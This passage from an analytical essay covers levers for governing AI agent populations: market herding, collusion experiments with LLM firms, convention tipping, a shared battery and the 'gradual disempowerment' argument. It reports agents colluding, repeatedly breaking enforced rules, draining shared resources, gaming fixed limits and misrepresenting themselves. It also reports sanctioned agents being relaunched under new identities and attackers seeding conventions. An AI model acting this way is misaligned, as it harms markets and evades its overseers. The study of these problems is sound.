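Here h is the part of an agent's view that reflects its own client, set at 0.4. Of the rest, a share ρ, set at 0.48, is common to all AI models. H, the concentration of providers, is 0.66. These values give a result of about 2.0. With ten equal providers, H falls to 0.1 and the result rises only to 3.1.

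Kohli measures danger by the agent-caused five-day fall that only 1% of periods exceed. This fall is about 1.4% in the base case, and the table shows how much each lever changed it.

| Lever | Change in severe falls | Share of days when the cap applied |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% | – |
| Much more personal advice | +6% | – |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | – |
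| Trades spread over five days | −24% | – |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% | – |
| Loose cap on agents' total trading | −27% | 10% |
| Tight cap on agents' total trading | −59% | 54% |
| Spread trades, varied settings and a medium cap | −63% | 0.7% |

Adding providers made no measurable difference because agents' opinions mostly move money from one share to another. The whole market falls when agents cut risk together, which they do because their automatic rules respond to the same signals. Adding noise to their views only made them trade far more, which cost clients over 2% a year. The combination in the last row had no measurable cost to clients, and the cap rarely took effect because the other two changes had already spread out the selling.

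The best lever depended on the rule that made agents sell. Varying the settings worked best for agents that respond to volatility, because they all see the same rise in volatility no matter how fast trading is. Spreading trades out worked best for agents that respond to losses, because selling a large holding slowly causes a smaller loss, which triggers fewer further sales.

Having several providers helps when one fails. When Kohli fed false pessimism to the dominant provider's agents, the market fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the affected provider was one of ten equal ones. Nagaraj argues that a shared model exposes all its agents to a common loss that adding agents can't dilute. Kohli's results suggest that this shared exposure matters for errors in the model itself, while market-wide selling depends more on the automatic rules around the model.

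An authority could easily miss the danger because agents barely changed yearly volatility, which was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. But in a replay of the 2020 crash, agents with 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. With the combined levers, they deepened it by about 2.5 points. Kohli proposes an indicator based on agents' total trading, price volatility and how strongly trades move prices. In tests on simulated markets, it predicted severe falls far better than the concentration of providers did. Trading platforms could report agents' total trading without revealing any client's trades.

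Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, so they never try to trip the cap. No one in the simulation trades ahead of the slow sales either, though real traders would have good reason to. The results are encouraging about accidental herding but do not address Brunnermeier's objection.

### Adjustable permeability

Walls between markets are one case of a wider choice about how permeable the boundary between an agent economy and the human economy should be. Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability as a property of the whole boundary, which doesn't tell an authority what to adjust. Elsa Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* (2026) divides the boundary into six gates that authorities could open, close or make conditional:

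- legal standing, such as the ability to make contracts
- financial services
- digital services
- the physical world
- scarce resources, mainly computing power and energy
- the labour market

Conditions would depend on what an agent can do without human approval. For example, an agent that can create or coordinate other agents could make ordinary payments but couldn't borrow or buy shares unless a person also approved. Donnat describes an extreme case in which an agent without this restriction creates many helpers, earns money, takes out a loan and buys control of the company that set its goals. Under the rule, the agent couldn't take out the loan without a person's approval.

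Removing one barrier can make it more dangerous to remove another. In Donnat's example, a firm removes the limits on its trading agent and lets it use derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. People still have to sign for the positions, so the risk stays contained. Later, regulators allow automated entities to make binding commitments, and clearing houses begin to accept orders directly from agents. Each change looks reasonable, but together they let the agent take on obligations faster than anyone can supervise it.

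Donnat's full scheme is too detailed to be a coarse lever. It rates agents on eight kinds of autonomy, which would give 256 types of agent even if each rating were only high or low. Its six gates, with three settings each, can combine in 729 ways. By Brunnermeier's reasoning, capable agents would find gaps in a system this detailed. A single rule about borrowing, applied to every agent that can create others, would be much closer to a coarse lever.

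Even that rule requires somebody to verify what an agent can do, and Donnat acknowledges that agents may misrepresent themselves. The framework also applies to one agent at a time, so it doesn't yet cover agents that each stay within the rules but pool their access. Some gates will also be hard to close again. If courts start enforcing contracts that agents have signed for themselves, closing the legal gate later would leave businesses with agreements they could no longer rely on.

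## Experiments with levers on populations of AI agents

Kohli's investment agents follow fixed rules, and Donnat's gates are still a proposal. Researchers have also begun to test levers on language models that choose their own actions, mostly in games with two to a few hundred players.

### Written rules and enforced rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of stopping AI agents from dividing a market between them. In each run, two agents managed rival firms that made the same two goods. Every round, each agent decided how much of each good to produce, and the price of a good fell as the firms' total output of it rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits.

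Two firms can earn more by dividing a market than by competing. Suppose they sell two goods, and each good's price is $100 minus half the total quantity made of it. Each firm can make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each has a different cheaper good. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both goods then sell for about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper good and leaves the other to its rival, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round.

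Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much specialisation among firms and concentration of production exceeded their levels under competition. A complete division scores 4, which they call severe collusion. One group of agents had no rules, and a second had prompts containing a constitution that forbade collusion. For the third, a program checked the firms' output against fixed limits and enforced public penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could reduce their fines by behaving well, and each agent read a notice of its status every round.

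| | No rules | Written constitution | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Each column covers 90 runs across six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The constitution's effect was inconsistent. It lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

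In the example, dividing the market adds $356 a round to a firm's profit, and a 35% fine on $1,800 costs the firm $630. That fine deters a firm only if the chance of being caught is above 56%. The agents kept breaking the rules. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and only nine runs had no warnings or penalties. It therefore worked at least partly by correcting firms repeatedly.

The main weakness is that the score used two of the measures that the program enforced limits on. Suppose each firm makes 36 units of its cheaper good and 24 of the other. The price is still $70 and each firm earns $1,560, more than under competition, but the run scores 0 because production looks less specialised and less concentrated than it would under competition. The program might still have caught this, because it also checked for firms whose output moved together or stayed too similar. Total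 profits fell by 16% under the enforced rules, which suggests that the agents colluded less, though fines may explain part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed limits.

### A warning, damages and a new competitor

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds and could communicate only through their prices. Garra compared two prompts, both with an instruction to maximise long-run profit. One also included an instruction to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the other included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

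The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge.

| Intervention | Prompt about protecting profit | Prompt about undercutting | Runs above the competitive price, first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages deducted from profit | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
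| New competitor with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The damages are based on an idea from the economist Joseph Harrington. A fixed fine costs a cartel the same whether it overcharges by 1% or 30%, so the cartel has no reason to moderate its prices. Garra's regulator instead kept a running total of each firm's overcharging. Each round, it deducted that total multiplied by a probability of detection that rose with prices. The agents saw only that they had earned less, and a keyword search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had worked out why. With the first prompt, deductions averaging less than 5% of profit kept prices within about 2.5% of the competitive level.

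The new competitor had a larger effect, although it wasn't aggressive and drew its prices at random around the old competitive price of 1.47. Adding a third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, but the agents' average price fell below that, from 1.73 to about 1.33. Garra cautions that prices below the competitive level may reflect too much pressure. New competitors have also broken up coordination between human firms. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, cite the French mobile phone market, where three operators avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, arrived in 2012. All three then launched budget brands.

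### Instructions against incentives

Together, the two studies suggest that telling agents not to collude is unreliable, and that changing what they earn or whom they compete with works better. Other instructions can still have a large effect. In Garra's experiment, changing the instructions about how to make money, by switching from the first prompt to the second, lowered the price index by 0.74, more than either the warning or the damages did.

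An agent's owner usually writes its prompt and may want high prices. The damages reduced the gap between the two prompts from 0.74 to 0.17, so prices depended much less on the prompt's wording. This may be the biggest advantage of damages over a warning, but the evidence is limited because Garra ran only seven games for each cell of the table and used a single model.

Both regulators also had information that real ones lack. The researchers chose the demand and the costs, so they could calculate exactly what competition would look like. A real regulator would have to estimate this, much as central banks estimate the output gap. If its estimate of the competitive price were 10% too low, it would penalise sellers who weren't colluding.

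Penalties also have to reach the right agent. Idowu and colleagues note that an owner can slightly alter a sanctioned agent and relaunch it under a new identity. In the two-firm example, a five-round suspension costs a competing firm about $7,200, so it won't deter anyone who can get a new identity for less. A new competitor puts pressure on everyone in the market, and the authority doesn't have to identify a culprit, but someone has to fund the competitor and supply real goods.

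An authority can also change the rules agents trade under. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the values and costs of four buyers and four sellers the same across five sets of trading rules. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central mechanism collected all the bids and matched them at once, compared with 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

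The best rules depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains with central matching but only 35% in a continuous auction, where agents arrive one at a time and accept or post offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 64% with central matching and 81% in the auction. A rule that works well for current agents might therefore work badly after their owners change models.

### A planner that sets taxes

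Taxes are a gentler incentive than fines. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Each worker had a life story and a skill level based on US census data, and chose how many hours to work. A planner, also a language model, set the tax rate for each income bracket, saw how the workers responded and then set new rates. The simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers.

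Karten and colleagues compared the planner with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula sets tax rates according to how much people cut their earnings in response to tax, how incomes are distributed and how much society values extra money for people at each income. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's rates raised simulated welfare 93% above its level under actual US rates, while a schedule inspired by Saez's formula raised it by 114%. The formula also did better with three brackets. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that the planner improved on Saez. The comparison is also uneven, because Karten and colleagues found the Saez schedules by searching for improvements near the planner's rates.

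The timing results are more useful for designing a lever. The planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare when it changed rates every 8 steps and 90% when it changed them every 128 steps. Waiting longer brought no further gain. The workers took about 120 steps to adjust to new rates, so a planner that changed rates sooner was judging each policy before the workers had adjusted to it.

The welfare gains are weak evidence about deployed agents. The researchers defined welfare with a formula that adds up what workers gain from income and lose from long hours. In the seven-bracket version, workers also lost utility if they judged that their taxes didn't suit them. A mismatch of one bracket could halve a worker's utility, so some of the 93% may come from satisfying opinions that the researchers put in the prompts. The workers could respond only by changing their hours, whereas a real agent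 might split its income between accounts or move its business elsewhere. The experiment shows that a planner can find good settings when given a score to maximise, but nobody has such a score for a population of agents with many owners.

### Conventions and committed minorities

A population can also settle on rules that no authority set. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 agents and repeatedly paired two of them at random. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five games and didn't know they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

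Some letters won more often than others, even when agents showed no preference in their first game, so testing each agent's first move would not have revealed the bias. In a version with only two letters, M and Q, the bias appeared by the third game. After one sequence of two failed games, agents picked M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, they picked Q only 45% of the time.

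Flint Ashery and colleagues then added a few agents that always used the other letter. Above a certain number, these *committed* agents converted the whole group. Experiments with people have put this threshold at about 25% of the group, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. For AI agents, the threshold varied widely between AI models and was higher when the group was biased towards the letter being replaced.

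A simple model shows why the threshold could vary so much. Agents in a large population remember their last five partners and switch to a new letter if enough of those partners used it. If three partners are enough, a committed minority of about 17% converts everyone. If two are enough, the minority only has to be 3%, but if four are needed, it has to be about 40%. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the threshold for AI agents also depends on group size, but settles at a stable share in large populations.

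An authority could use this as a lever. For example, a marketplace operator might run a few hundred agents that always ask for a receipt and refuse to deal without one. If asking for receipts became the convention, it would sustain itself and the operator could withdraw its agents. Reversing the change would take another committed minority, possibly a much larger one.

Attackers can do the same, and in an open market they probably have the advantage. In a population of 10,000, a threshold of 3% means 300 agents, which a single owner could run. An attacker needs to find only one convention that is easy to overturn, while the operator has to protect all of them. The operator controls who enters and who meets whom, so it could limit the share of encounters involving any one owner's agents. But it would have to know which agents belong to the same owner, as it would for a fair cap on payments.

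*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology". That criticism applies mainly when the models stand in for people, whereas Flint Ashery and colleagues were studying the agents themselves. A bigger problem for seeding is that no letter in their experiment was worth more than another, so agents lost nothing by switching. When agents profit from a habit, a minority may not be enough to change it. In Cahyono's experiment on sticky collusion, one agent in each pair was an honest newcomer, yet its partner usually kept breaking the rule.

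### A shared battery

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of one model a shared 60-kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery. It started half full and recharged fastest at that level, following the same kind of formula as the fish stock in the earlier example. Without reducing their use, the agents together needed 11 kWh from it each night. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents to keep their own power on throughout the run and mentioned that heavy use could reduce the battery's capacity for everyone. The agents couldn't communicate.

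The researchers varied how fast the battery recharged. When it could replace at least 11 kWh a day, the agents kept it at or very close to half full. When it could replace at most 9.2 kWh, they practically emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs.

The agents could have avoided this by cutting some of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish agents would have preserved the battery if they had valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90% they would have drained it, roughly as the models did. Longer reasoning helped only Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, whose average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46% to 10%. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3 did not improve.

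A limit set as a share of the stock looks promising, though the study didn't test a remedy. A rule that let agents take 23% of the stored energy each night would have kept the battery about half full, according to its recharging formula and ignoring wear. The agents would have received about 9.2 of the 11 kWh they needed and had to do without the rest or buy it from the grid.

### Rewards for agents that learn in unknown ways

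A temporary reward can sometimes move agents to a better outcome that lasts after the reward ends. Suppose two agents each choose to hunt or gather. If both hunt, each gets 5, and if both gather, each gets 2. If only one hunts, the hunter gets nothing and the gatherer gets 4. When each expects the other to hunt half the time, hunting yields 2.5 on average and gathering yields 3, so both drift towards gathering. If an authority adds a bonus of 1 for hunting, hunting yields 3.5 on average and both drift towards hunting instead. Once each hunts more than two-thirds of the time, hunting yields more even without the bonus, so the authority can remove it.

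The size and timing of the bonus depend on how the agents learn, which the authority may not know. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, tested this with simulated agents that learned either quickly or slowly. A plan designed for fast learners succeeded with slow ones 13% of the time. A plan designed for slow learners worked on both, but it cost 46% more than necessary when the agents were fast. A third plan estimated the agents' learning speed from their responses and adjusted as it went. It succeeded 87% of the time with slow learners and 99% with fast ones, for whom it cost about 9% more than necessary.

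In a harder test with ten agents, there were about a million possible combinations of learning rules. Huang and colleagues first chose rewards that would help reveal which rules the agents were using, as an active adaptive manager would, and almost always identified the right combination within 30 steps. With random rewards, this took more than 300 steps.

The method assumes that the true learning rule is on the authority's list and that agents respond only to current rewards, given their present strategy. An agent that remembers earlier rewards or anticipates later ones violates the second assumption. For example, an agent that works out that the bonus will end once it hunts reliably could gather occasionally to keep receiving it. The Lucas critique applies here again, and it applies much more to capable AI agents than to the simple learners in these tests.

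### From small games to real populations

Lee and colleagues argue that none of these settings amounts to a society. The agents in the naming game have no aims that could conflict. The firms in *Institutional AI* do, but there are only two and their options are tightly restricted. Lee and colleagues also warn that population growth alone can make a rule fail. A system for taking turns might work for a few agents but break down when thousands flood the channel to get in first.

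The small scale of these experiments affects their results in different ways. Collusion is easiest when a few firms meet repeatedly and can watch one another, so two-firm experiments probably overstate the danger in a market with thousands of independent sellers. The battery experiment may understate the danger of overuse in larger groups. An agent that takes too much bears a quarter of the harm in a group of four but would bear only 0.1% in a group of 1,000, so it would have less reason to hold back. The tipping threshold for conventions may carry over best, since it seems to settle at a fixed share of the population as groups grow.

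All of these experiments were also closed. The researchers decided who took part and what they could do, whereas real agents can leave, launch copies of themselves or make side deals through another channel. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large and much more open, but Lee and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell how far users are steering their agents' posts. An authority that moved a lever there would struggle to tell whether the agents or their owners had responded.

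## Who sets the direction, and whether they can use the lever

The researchers who ran these experiments could change a rule or a payoff whenever they liked, but real authorities often can't. A lever can fail because moving it has little effect, as when agents colluded almost as much after reading a constitution that forbade collusion. An effective lever can also fail because the people who hold it can't or won't move it. Replacing the lever addresses only the first problem. The second requires giving the lever to someone else or reducing the pressure on its present holder.

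### Arthur Burns and the anguish of central banking

Arthur Burns chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, during the Great Inflation. In September 1979 he gave a lecture in Belgrade on why central bankers who hated inflation had failed to stop it. He said the Fed had "the power to abort the inflation" at any point in the previous fifteen years, but didn't use it because it was "caught up in the philosophic and political currents" of the time. Voters expected the government to protect jobs and expand benefits, and Congress and the administration attacked the Fed whenever it tightened policy. It tightened in 1966, 1969 and 1974, but stopped too early each time.

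This explanation is convenient for a man who had been in charge. Weise (2008), in *Political constraints on monetary policy during the Great Inflation*, checked it against speeches and the records of the Fed's rate-setting committee from 1969 to 1981. Committee members knew that a serious effort to reduce inflation would be unpopular, so they chose gradualism. They would let growth slow but not stop, and they eased policy when a recession threatened. Burns had warned bankers in 1970 that a serious recession would bring "the outcries of an enraged citizenry" and force the government to reverse course.

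The main rival explanation is that officials misjudged the economy, and Orphanides argued that they misjudged the output gap. Weise accepts that this mattered at times, but finds that the committee also eased at key moments despite strong evidence that easing would be inflationary. The records are good evidence that politics influenced decisions, but they can't show how much of the inflation politics caused.

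Burns feared that Congress would retaliate against the Fed, and that Congress and the president would spend heavily to offset any recession the Fed caused. Such spending would have made the lever ineffective as well as unpopular, so the two kinds of failure can overlap. Selgin, in *The futility of central banking*, reads the lecture as an admission that the Fed had the means but lacked the will. Democracy Journal's *Rethinking Arthur Burns* is kinder, and argues that Burns understood that monetary policy is political as well as technical. Burns conceded that the Fed may have overestimated the risks of tightening further.

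He ended by calling it "illusory" to expect central banks to stop the inflation (quoted in Mises Institute, 2005). Paul Volcker, then the Fed's chair, left the Belgrade meetings early, according to Brookings' *New Challenges for Central Bankers* (1999). The Fed began its drastic tightening six days after the lecture.

The law had given Volcker no new lever. *The Reform of October 1979* (Lindsey, Orphanides and Rasche, 2004) describes how divided the committee had been earlier that year under G. William Miller. Between January and early August, the committee raised its interest rate only from 10% to about 10.6% while inflation rose from about 9% to 11%, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms. Volcker, then vice chair, voted against that policy twice. When President Carter interviewed him for chairman, Volcker said that policy would have to be tighter and that the Fed must keep its independence,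 and Carter still appointed him.

Weise argues that this was possible because inflation had reached crisis level and the public now wanted painful measures. An authority that can act only in a crisis will act late, which is especially dangerous when the damage is hard to reverse.

### Catch limits above scientific advice

EU fisheries ministers meet each year to set *total allowable catches*, the legal limits for each fish stock. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises them on how much crews can sustainably catch. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared the limits with this advice for 2001 to 2015. Ministers exceeded the advice by an average of about 471,000 tonnes a year, or 20%. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but ministers still set about seven limits in ten above the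 advice, as often as before.

The 20% average isn't a net figure, because it treats a limit below the advice as if it matched the advice. If ministers allowed 100 tonnes too much of one fish and 100 tonnes too little of another, the excess would be 100 tonnes, not zero. Carpenter and colleagues argue, reasonably, that catching less of one stock doesn't necessarily help another.

The way countries divide the catch encourages high limits. Each country gets a nearly fixed percentage of each EU limit, so a minister can get more fish for the crews at home mainly by raising the total. If a country's share is 30%, raising the limit by 1,000 tonnes brings its crews 300 tonnes this year. The losses come later, and other countries bear most of them. Spain and Portugal, which were advised to make the deepest cuts, also exceeded the advice by the most, at 37%.

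New Economics Foundation's *Landing the Blame* (2020) reports a similar decline, from 39% to 10% between 2001 and 2019. The decline wasn't steady, as the foundation had earlier estimated that the excess rose from 9% in 2018 to 16% in 2019 (Saving Seafood, 2019). The foundation campaigns on this issue, and Carpenter worked there. The NFFO, a fishing industry group, objects in *Who's to Blame for Landing the Blame?* that ministers must weigh more than the advice for single stocks. For example, cod and haddock often end up in the same net, so a very low cod limit can close a healthy haddock fishery. That might justify some of the excess, but it doesn't easily explain why the excess was so common.

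More recently, the European Commission (2025) said that ministers had set 81% of the relevant Atlantic catch limits for 2026 in line with advice on sustainable yields. This figure counts limits rather than tonnes and covers only stocks that the EU manages alone, so it isn't comparable with the earlier percentages. Shared stocks are harder to protect. The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025) reports that most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission opposed an EU proposal in November 2025 to follow the advice on mackerel. Britain still has this problem after leaving the EU. The environmental law group ClientEarth reports that fewer than half of the limits Britain negotiated for 2025 followed the advice.

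### Handing the lever to an independent body

Politicians who misuse a lever can hand it to officials whom voters can't remove. Economists' main argument for doing this is *time inconsistency*, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977 and Robert Barro and David Gordon applied to inflation in 1983. A policy is time-inconsistent if a government wants to promise it but will want to break the promise later.

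Suppose, as in the earlier Phillips curve example, that each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. The government wants to minimize a loss equal to the square of inflation's distance from 2%, minus 4 for each extra 1% of output. If people expect 2% inflation, raising it to 3% adds 1 to the loss through inflation but subtracts 2 through higher output, so the government is tempted to do it. People see this and expect 3%. Returning to 2% would then subtract 1 from the loss but add 2, because output would fall below trend, so inflation stays at 3% with no extra output.

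Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who cares less about output than they do. If the official values an extra 1% of output at 1 instead of 4, expected and actual inflation will both be 2.25%. But such an official would also do less to soften a recession.

The theory doesn't describe Burns very well. Alan Blinder, a former Fed vice chair, objected in his 1998 book *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* that real central bankers aren't eager to create surprise inflation. Burns wasn't either, by his own account. He feared retaliation, and independence could still help with that, because officials who are hard to dismiss can more safely make unpopular decisions.

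Early evidence for central bank independence looked strong. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries using data from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse where banks were independent.

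Adam Posen replied that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation may get both independent central banks and low inflation, without one causing the other. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found no clear effect of independence after allowing for other differences between countries. Legal independence can also mean little in practice. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that it predicted inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor. The Fed under Burns was one of the more independent central banks on paper.

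Thomas Drechsel (2024) studied political pressure on the Federal Reserve using records of contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's treatment of Fed chair Arthur Burns to identify the effects of pressure, and estimated that pressure to cut interest rates raises prices persistently without raising output. In Turkey, President Erdoğan had dismissed three central bank governors in under two years by March 2021. That autumn the bank cut its interest rate from 19% to 14%, and over the next year inflation rose from about 20% to 85%. World energy prices contributed, but inflation in most countries stayed far lower.

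Central bank independence probably helps when politicians respect it, and by 2026 their respect for it was in doubt even in the United States. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The law allows a president to dismiss board members only "for cause", and the Supreme Court heard arguments on the case in January 2026. The same month, Fed chair Jerome Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened him with a criminal indictment over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressure over interest rates.

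Others object to central bank independence because interest rates help some people and hurt others, and voters can't remove the officials who set them. A rise rewards savers but puts some workers out of a job. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 against giving so much power to a few people outside political control. One answer is to delegate only the lever, as in Britain, where since 1997 the government has set the inflation target and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate only when they can set a clear goal and check whether officials are meeting it, and when officials won't have to make big choices about who gains and loses.

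GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) describes an "overfishing ratchet", in which the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) overestimates a fish stock, the European Commission proposes a catch limit above ICES's advice, and ministers approve that limit or a higher one. Some limits allowed more fish to be caught than were in the water. Rainer Froese and his co-authors want an institution as independent as a central bank to set a maximum catch that ministers can't exceed.

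Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025) call this undemocratic in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* and add that ICES is already independent. They also argue that science can't settle whether the Baltic should have more cod or more sprat, or how many fishing businesses to sacrifice for a faster recovery. They point out that the share of Atlantic stocks that EU crews overfish fell from just under 75% in 2004 to almost 20% in 2023. GEOMAR says about 70% of stocks in northern EU waters are overfished, shrunken or collapsed. Both figures can be true, because a stock may stay small for years after crews stop overfishing it.

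Under a compromise like Britain's, elected politicians would choose the aim for each sea and an independent body would calculate the limits. This wouldn't help if the body's estimates were too high. It would also be hard to copy for AI agents, because nobody has agreed on a target for an agent population that is as easy to check as 2% inflation.

### The internet, where nobody holds the whole lever

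The internet has no operator, but the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinates its names and addresses. ICANN decides which domain endings, such as .com or .africa, exist and which organisations run them, and it hands out large blocks of addresses to five regional registries. In 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm.

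ICANN can't remove a web page, tell a network where to send traffic or make anyone adopt a security standard. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russian domains such as .ru. ICANN refused, saying its role was to keep the internet working, not to punish countries. If it had agreed, websites under those names could have become unreachable for most people, though computers in Russia could still have connected by other means. The IETF, whose standards are voluntary, has even less power over individuals. Anyone can take part in its discussions, which aim for rough consensus.

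Until 2016 the US government had formal control over the internet's central records of names, addresses and protocol numbers. ICANN maintained them under a contract with the Commerce Department, which approved each change to the *root zone*, the master list of domain endings. The approval was mostly an administrative check, but the government could have awarded the contract to another organization. On 1 October 2016 the contract expired and the department's approval role ended. An ICANN affiliate now maintains the records. Representatives of companies, governments, technical groups and internet users gained the power to reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove its directors.

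Users noticed nothing, and ICANN is still subject to American law. The handover made it harder for any one government to misuse the list, but it also left nobody able to order a rapid change across the whole internet. Control of AI agents' protocols is moving in the same direction. Google has handed A2A, and Anthropic has handed MCP, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit consortium that can host a standard but can't compel anyone to follow it.

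### Levers that remain while their effect fades

People might keep all their votes, regulators and central banks but gradually lose influence over the outcome. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thinking.
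2. AI will replace much of that work, because firms and governments that rely on people will lose to those that don't.
3. People's deliberate ways of steering these systems, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, will then have less effect.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Loss of influence in one system will lead to loss of influence in the others.

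"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, even if each AI system does what its designers intend.

The loss of influence could be hard to see. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Suppose an economy grows from $100 to $1,000 while people's spending doubles from $70 to $140. People would be twice as rich, but a boycott by a tenth of them would remove only 1.4% of total spending, down from 7%.

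The historical evidence is mixed on whether institutions serve people because they need them. Slave economies depended completely on their workers and treated them terribly. Modern states support pensioners who will never work again, but pensioners have votes and working relatives. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, which it found when it was already democratic. Nobody knows how institutions would treat a population in which hardly anyone was needed, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of being needed is hard to recognise because it has never been absent.

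AI may not remove the need for people either. The share of US income that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks while AI could compete at nearly all mental work. Even then, firms might still hire people for less valuable jobs, since computing power used for one job isn't available for another, but those jobs could pay too little to live on. Laws can also require a human judge or doctor, but only while people have enough political power to keep those laws.

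People without jobs can still vote, so voters could choose to tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a state living on such taxes would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and that AI could help the state influence what those citizens think. These are reasons why officials might want to ignore voters, but they are less convincing as an account of how officials would get away with it while elections still decided who held office.

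The remaining premises also give some reason for hope. An AI system that helps a firm exploit a loophole could also help a regulator find it. Governments have often used political power to limit economic power, as when they shortened factory hours and broke up monopolies. Whether they would do so again depends partly on how quickly firms turn new wealth into political influence.

The argument describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how likely it is or how fast it would work. It is still a reason for people to check occasionally that their levers work. If, as Brunnermeier fears, people come to depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm, the right to switch it off gives them little control.

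### Whether setting the conditions counts as oversight

Coarse levers set the conditions in which agents act without controlling their individual actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) defends a version of this approach for a person who uses an agent, though some would say that setting conditions isn't human oversight at all.

Their example is a research leader whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies, books meetings and turns down minor requests. If it handles 40 items an hour, 24 hours a day, and she spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checking takes eight hours a day, and she might as well do without the agent. If she looks only at monthly totals, she may learn too late that it has been rude to journalists or revealed unpublished results.

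In *anticipatory oversight*, a human overseer first writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which contains rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. The agent then works alone within that agenda. Afterwards she inspects the agent's logs and its reasons for what it did, and revises the agenda. The process can fail if she specifies the wrong thing, the system translates her wishes badly into constraints, the agent doesn't comply, or her inspection misses the problem. Because she had the chance to take precautions, she must answer for the results even if she wasn't at fault.

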